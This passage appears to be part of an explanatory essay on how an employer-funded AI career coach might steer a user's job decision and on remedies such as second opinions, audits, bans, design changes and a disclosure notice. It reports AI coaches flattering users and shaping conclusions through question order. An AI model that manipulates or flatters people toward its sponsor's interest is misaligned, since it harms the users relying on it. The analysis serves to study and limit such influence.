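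In another experiment, the mere possibility that someone would buy a second opinion for $2 had a similar effect. First advisers exaggerated by 173 dots on average, compared with 112 when no second opinion was available. About 71% of people bought the second opinion, and those who trusted their first adviser most were the least likely to buy it.

When the second adviser knew the exact answer and cost only 50 cents, first advisers exaggerated by 70 dots, about half as much as when the second adviser was expensive, poorly informed or both, and 80.4% of the people they advised answered correctly. Sah and Loewenstein think first advisers exaggerated less because the second adviser would probably expose them.

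Nobody knows the right answer to Mira's question, as someone could with a count of dots. A second coach that starts with gains is biased the other way, and one built on a similar model may share tendencies that neither firm has noticed. A friend knows her better but may badly want her to stay.

A second adviser could judge the conversation more easily than the conclusion. Without knowing what Mira really wants, a careers counsellor who read the transcript might point out that the coach had asked about her friends four times and never returned to her remark about stale work. If a firm knew that counsellors would often read its transcripts, it would have some of the same reason to hold back as advisers facing a cheap expert.

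But she may not ask for such help. In Robertson's study, people with no adviser made the largest errors and were the most confident, while people with two advisers and full disclosure were the most accurate and the least confident. Some laws require a second opinion. Robertson mentions American states that make older homeowners see an independent adviser before taking a reverse mortgage, and Oregon's rule that a second doctor must confirm a request for assisted death. Requiring this of everyone with a job offer would be excessive, but a firm could include a short review by a counsellor unless the user declined it.

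### Comparing procedures, with better numbers

The designer of Mira's coach has already tested two orders on different people and can report how far the results differ. Such a comparison can reveal unintended influences, which a test of willingness or a look at one transcript can't reliably do. A proper comparison takes more work than the made-up example has suggested so far.

Testing each order on 100 people gives only a rough estimate of the difference between them. If 60% decline after one order and 40% after the other, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points. With 1,000 people for each order and the same percentages, it would run from about 16 to 24. The smaller test therefore doesn't support a notice that says "at least 20 in 100".

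Besides the order, the designer can vary the rule for repeating remarks and the rule for stopping. Two options for each make eight versions of the coach. An honest report would give the gap between the versions with the highest and lowest rates of refusal, but picking the extremes of eight uncertain results exaggerates that gap, so the designer would have to test those two versions again on new people.

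Even an accurate average could mislead Mira, because some people are much more easily swayed than others. If users wrote down their views beforehand, the designer could report results for people who started with the same view as hers. The table splits the original 200 people by starting view, using invented figures that add up to the same totals. The last column shows the smallest possible share of refusals that were due to the order, among people who refused after seeing losses first.

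| View written down beforehand | Declined after losses first | Declined after gains first | Refusals due to the order, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards staying | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 7% |
| Undecided | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 62% |
| Leaning towards going | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 29% |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 33% |

From the totals alone, Mira's chance of having an order-dependent conclusion was at least one in three. If she had written that she was leaning towards staying, that minimum would fall to 7%, and she could reasonably stop worrying unless she had some other reason to doubt the coach. If she had written that she was undecided, it would rise to 62%, a good reason to think again before answering the employer. These are still figures for a group, and a real designer would need thousands of users to estimate them. But they are much more useful than a general average,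 and the designer can get them by asking each user one question before the coach starts.

### Letting the user go back

Mira could also compare procedures herself if the coach's interface supported it. Kimm and Tan (2025), in *ChatGraPhT*, built an interface that shows a conversation as a map instead of a single column. The user can start a new branch from any earlier reply and later merge two branches into one new question. In their first prototype, the AI received only the messages on the current branch. With a coach like that, Mira could talk about losses, go back to the start, talk about gains, and then ask the coach to consider both.

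Mira would still remember the first branch, so the second would be no more independent of it than a new conversation would be. The map's advantage is that she can see at a glance when a conversation is lopsided, for example when five branches lead to her friends and one to her work. In an ordinary chat, she would have to scroll back and count.

Only Kimm and Tan tried the system in their evaluation. One of them found that branching made it easier to go back and question the assumption behind the first prompt. That is encouraging about the kind of thinking the system supports, but it isn't evidence of what ordinary users would conclude. The final version also has a second AI agent that monitors the whole map, suggests themes the user may have missed and can insert questions. It could steer people as much as any coach, and more persuasively if they thought its overview was impartial.

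### Telling auditors instead of users

A designer could give the full details to an independent auditor so that Mira doesn't have to read them. An auditor can understand a scoring formula, read thousands of conversations and run the coach repeatedly on the same input. Nepal and colleagues read conversations on that scale and so discovered how often the career agent praised people.

A bill analysis from the California Legislature describes an early version of SB 243 that would have required operators to undergo third-party compliance audits and post a summary of the results. The enacted law requires neither. In September 2026, however, the state's governor signed another law requiring chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of risks to children and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

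An audit of Mira's coach could establish whether it follows its instructions, whether the figures in its notice are true, and whether the employer can read what she writes. Deciding whether the coach had passed would be harder, because there is no agreed limit on how many decisions the order of questions may change. A regulator could set one, say ten in 100, without claiming that either order is correct, much as a speed limit doesn't depend on there being one right speed. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but a firm whose question order changed 20 decisions in 100 would have to redesign its coach instead of just publishing the figure.

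Auditors can have conflicts of interest too. Robertson quotes research on accounting firms, which have reason to avoid criticising the managers who hire and pay them. If the coach's maker chose and paid the auditor, Mira would still be relying on someone with something to gain. A regulator could instead assign auditors and charge the firm a fixed fee. Auditors would also have to read private conversations, so users would need a way to opt out, and the remaining conversations might not be representative.

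### Taking the money out

The most direct remedy is to remove the employer's interest. American law already bans some conflicts of interest, for example by forbidding doctors to take kickbacks for referring patients. A ban doesn't depend on what Mira reads, as disclosure does, and it also covers firms that would take the money if the choice were left to them.

Robertson points out that whoever creates a conflict of interest is often subsidising the advice, and without the subsidy people may get no advice at all. In his experiment, people with no adviser made much larger errors than those whose biased adviser had disclosed the conflict. Mira may be unable to pay for a coach herself.

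But the coin-jar advisers knew far more than the people they advised. Robertson calculated that the estimates of people with no adviser were more than four times as far from the jars' true values as the advisers' estimates. He argues that a ban makes more sense where advisers know little that their clients don't. A coach may have more information than Mira about how to organise a decision, but it surely has less about her friends, her work and what she could bear to leave. If her employer's coach were no longer available, she would lose some help with thinking, but she could get much of it by making a two-column list.

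Short of a ban, the employer could pay a fixed fee for all its staff and receive no information about who used the coach or how many of them later resigned. The employer would still gain if Mira stayed, but the firm could no longer win a contract by showing that its users stay, so it would have less reason to keep the version of the coach that best persuades them to. When the contract comes up for renewal, an employer that counts its resignations each year may still work out whether the coach is saving it money. A contract for several years, or payment through a fund that serves many employers, would therefore protect users better.

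None of this affects the leanings that arise without any money behind them.

### Changing what the coach does

New York's new law attempts to change the conversation itself, which most disclosure rules avoid. A coach that doesn't flatter needs no warning about flattery, and it also protects people who don't read the notices. Conlon and Schwardmann's results give some reason to expect a benefit, because their chatbot did less to bring opposing people together when they made it more sycophantic.

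An instruction is not enough, as the career agent's praise showed. Companies have to train the behaviour, test for it, and test again when the underlying model changes. New York's definitions could also rule out useful features. An unprompted question about how Mira feels may be what she needs, and a coach that saves nothing from previous days can't remind her of what she wrote last week.

A designer could try to make the coach's opening question matter less, though they can't train the coach to be neutral about the order of questions. The coach might ask one question about losses, then one about gains, and keep alternating until Mira had said as much as she wanted about both. The designer would then test this version starting with losses and starting with gains. If 52 in 100 people declined after one opening and 48 after the other (again, made-up figures), the opening would account for a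 gap of 4 points instead of 20.

But a small gap isn't enough to recommend a coach. A coach that praised the present job at every turn might lead 95 in 100 people to decline the offer, whichever question came first. The gap would be zero because the coach steered everyone so hard. The designer would also need a comparison group, such as people who wrote down reasons for both options and thought about them for a day. That group isn't a neutral standard either, but if 50 in 100 of its members declined, the designer would need to explain the coach's 95, and "people overlook their losses" would hardly be enough.

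### A notice for Mira's coach

Suppose the coach's maker adopted several of these measures but kept the employer's money and the original order of questions. The public careers service runs the tests, checks the figures and issues the notice. Before Mira sees it, a screen asks her which way she leans and what would be a good reason to change her mind. She writes that she is undecided. The next screen reads:

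> This notice comes from the public careers service. Your employer pays for the coach you are about to use and saves money if you stay, but cannot see your conversation or find out whether you had one. The coach asks everyone what they would lose before it asks what they would gain, because its designer thinks people overlook their losses. You wrote that you are undecided. Of people who wrote the same and read this notice, 65 in 100 turned the job down when losses came first, and 25 in 100 when gains came first. Neither order is the correct one. At the end, the coach will show you some of your remarks again. Nobody has measured how its choice of remarks affects people. We suggest listing what you would gain by moving and waiting a day before you decide. If you ask, one of our counsellors will read the conversation with you for free.

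This notice is about 160 words long and takes about 40 seconds to read. It appears before the first question because a warning seems to work better early. In Robertson's experiment, people who learned about the adviser's interest before the advice made smaller errors on the first jar than those who learned afterwards ($4.57 against $5.63), but the difference was not detectable over all six jars. The notice comes from a third party and promises privacy because Sah and colleagues found that both reduced the pressure to go along with a distrusted adviser. It also tells Mira why the order exists and that everyone gets it, so that she is less likely to think the coach chose it for her.

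The figures come from people who had read the notice, because reading it might change how much the order affects them. If the service had tested only people who hadn't read it, Mira would learn how strongly the coach affects users who are less informed than she is. The notice is therefore awkward to write. The service must show people a draft with provisional figures, measure what they decide, correct the figures and test again. A few rounds would probably be enough, unless readers reacted strongly to small changes in the figures.

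Robertson's results also give a reason to worry about including any figures. He told some people that advisers with this conflict gave advice $7.68 too high on average. They could have subtracted $7.68, but their average error was no smaller than that of people who had learned only about the conflict. Some did subtract, while others decided that the advice was worthless and relied on their own much poorer guesses. The share who did at least as well as a typical person with an unbiased adviser rose from 11% to 21%, a difference just short of statistical significance. A precise figure may therefore help people who know how to use it and harm others. Mira can't correct a decision by subtracting 40 points from it, so the notice lists things she can do instead.

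She can't learn from it whether her own answer depended on the order. If she declines, there is at least a 62% chance that it did. Listing the gains, waiting a day, seeing a counsellor and then declining again would lower that chance, but nobody has measured by how much.

The notice also can't keep her from rushing through it, though the designer could check afterwards whether she had understood it. It covers only what someone has tested, which leaves out the coach's way of repeating remarks. She can check that only by reading the transcript suspiciously or asking the counsellor to.

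The larger difficulty is that a firm could show Mira the same notice without the arrangements behind it. The privacy statement is useful to her only if the employer can't see the conversation, and the figures are useful only if someone outside the firm has checked them, since the firm could have invented them.
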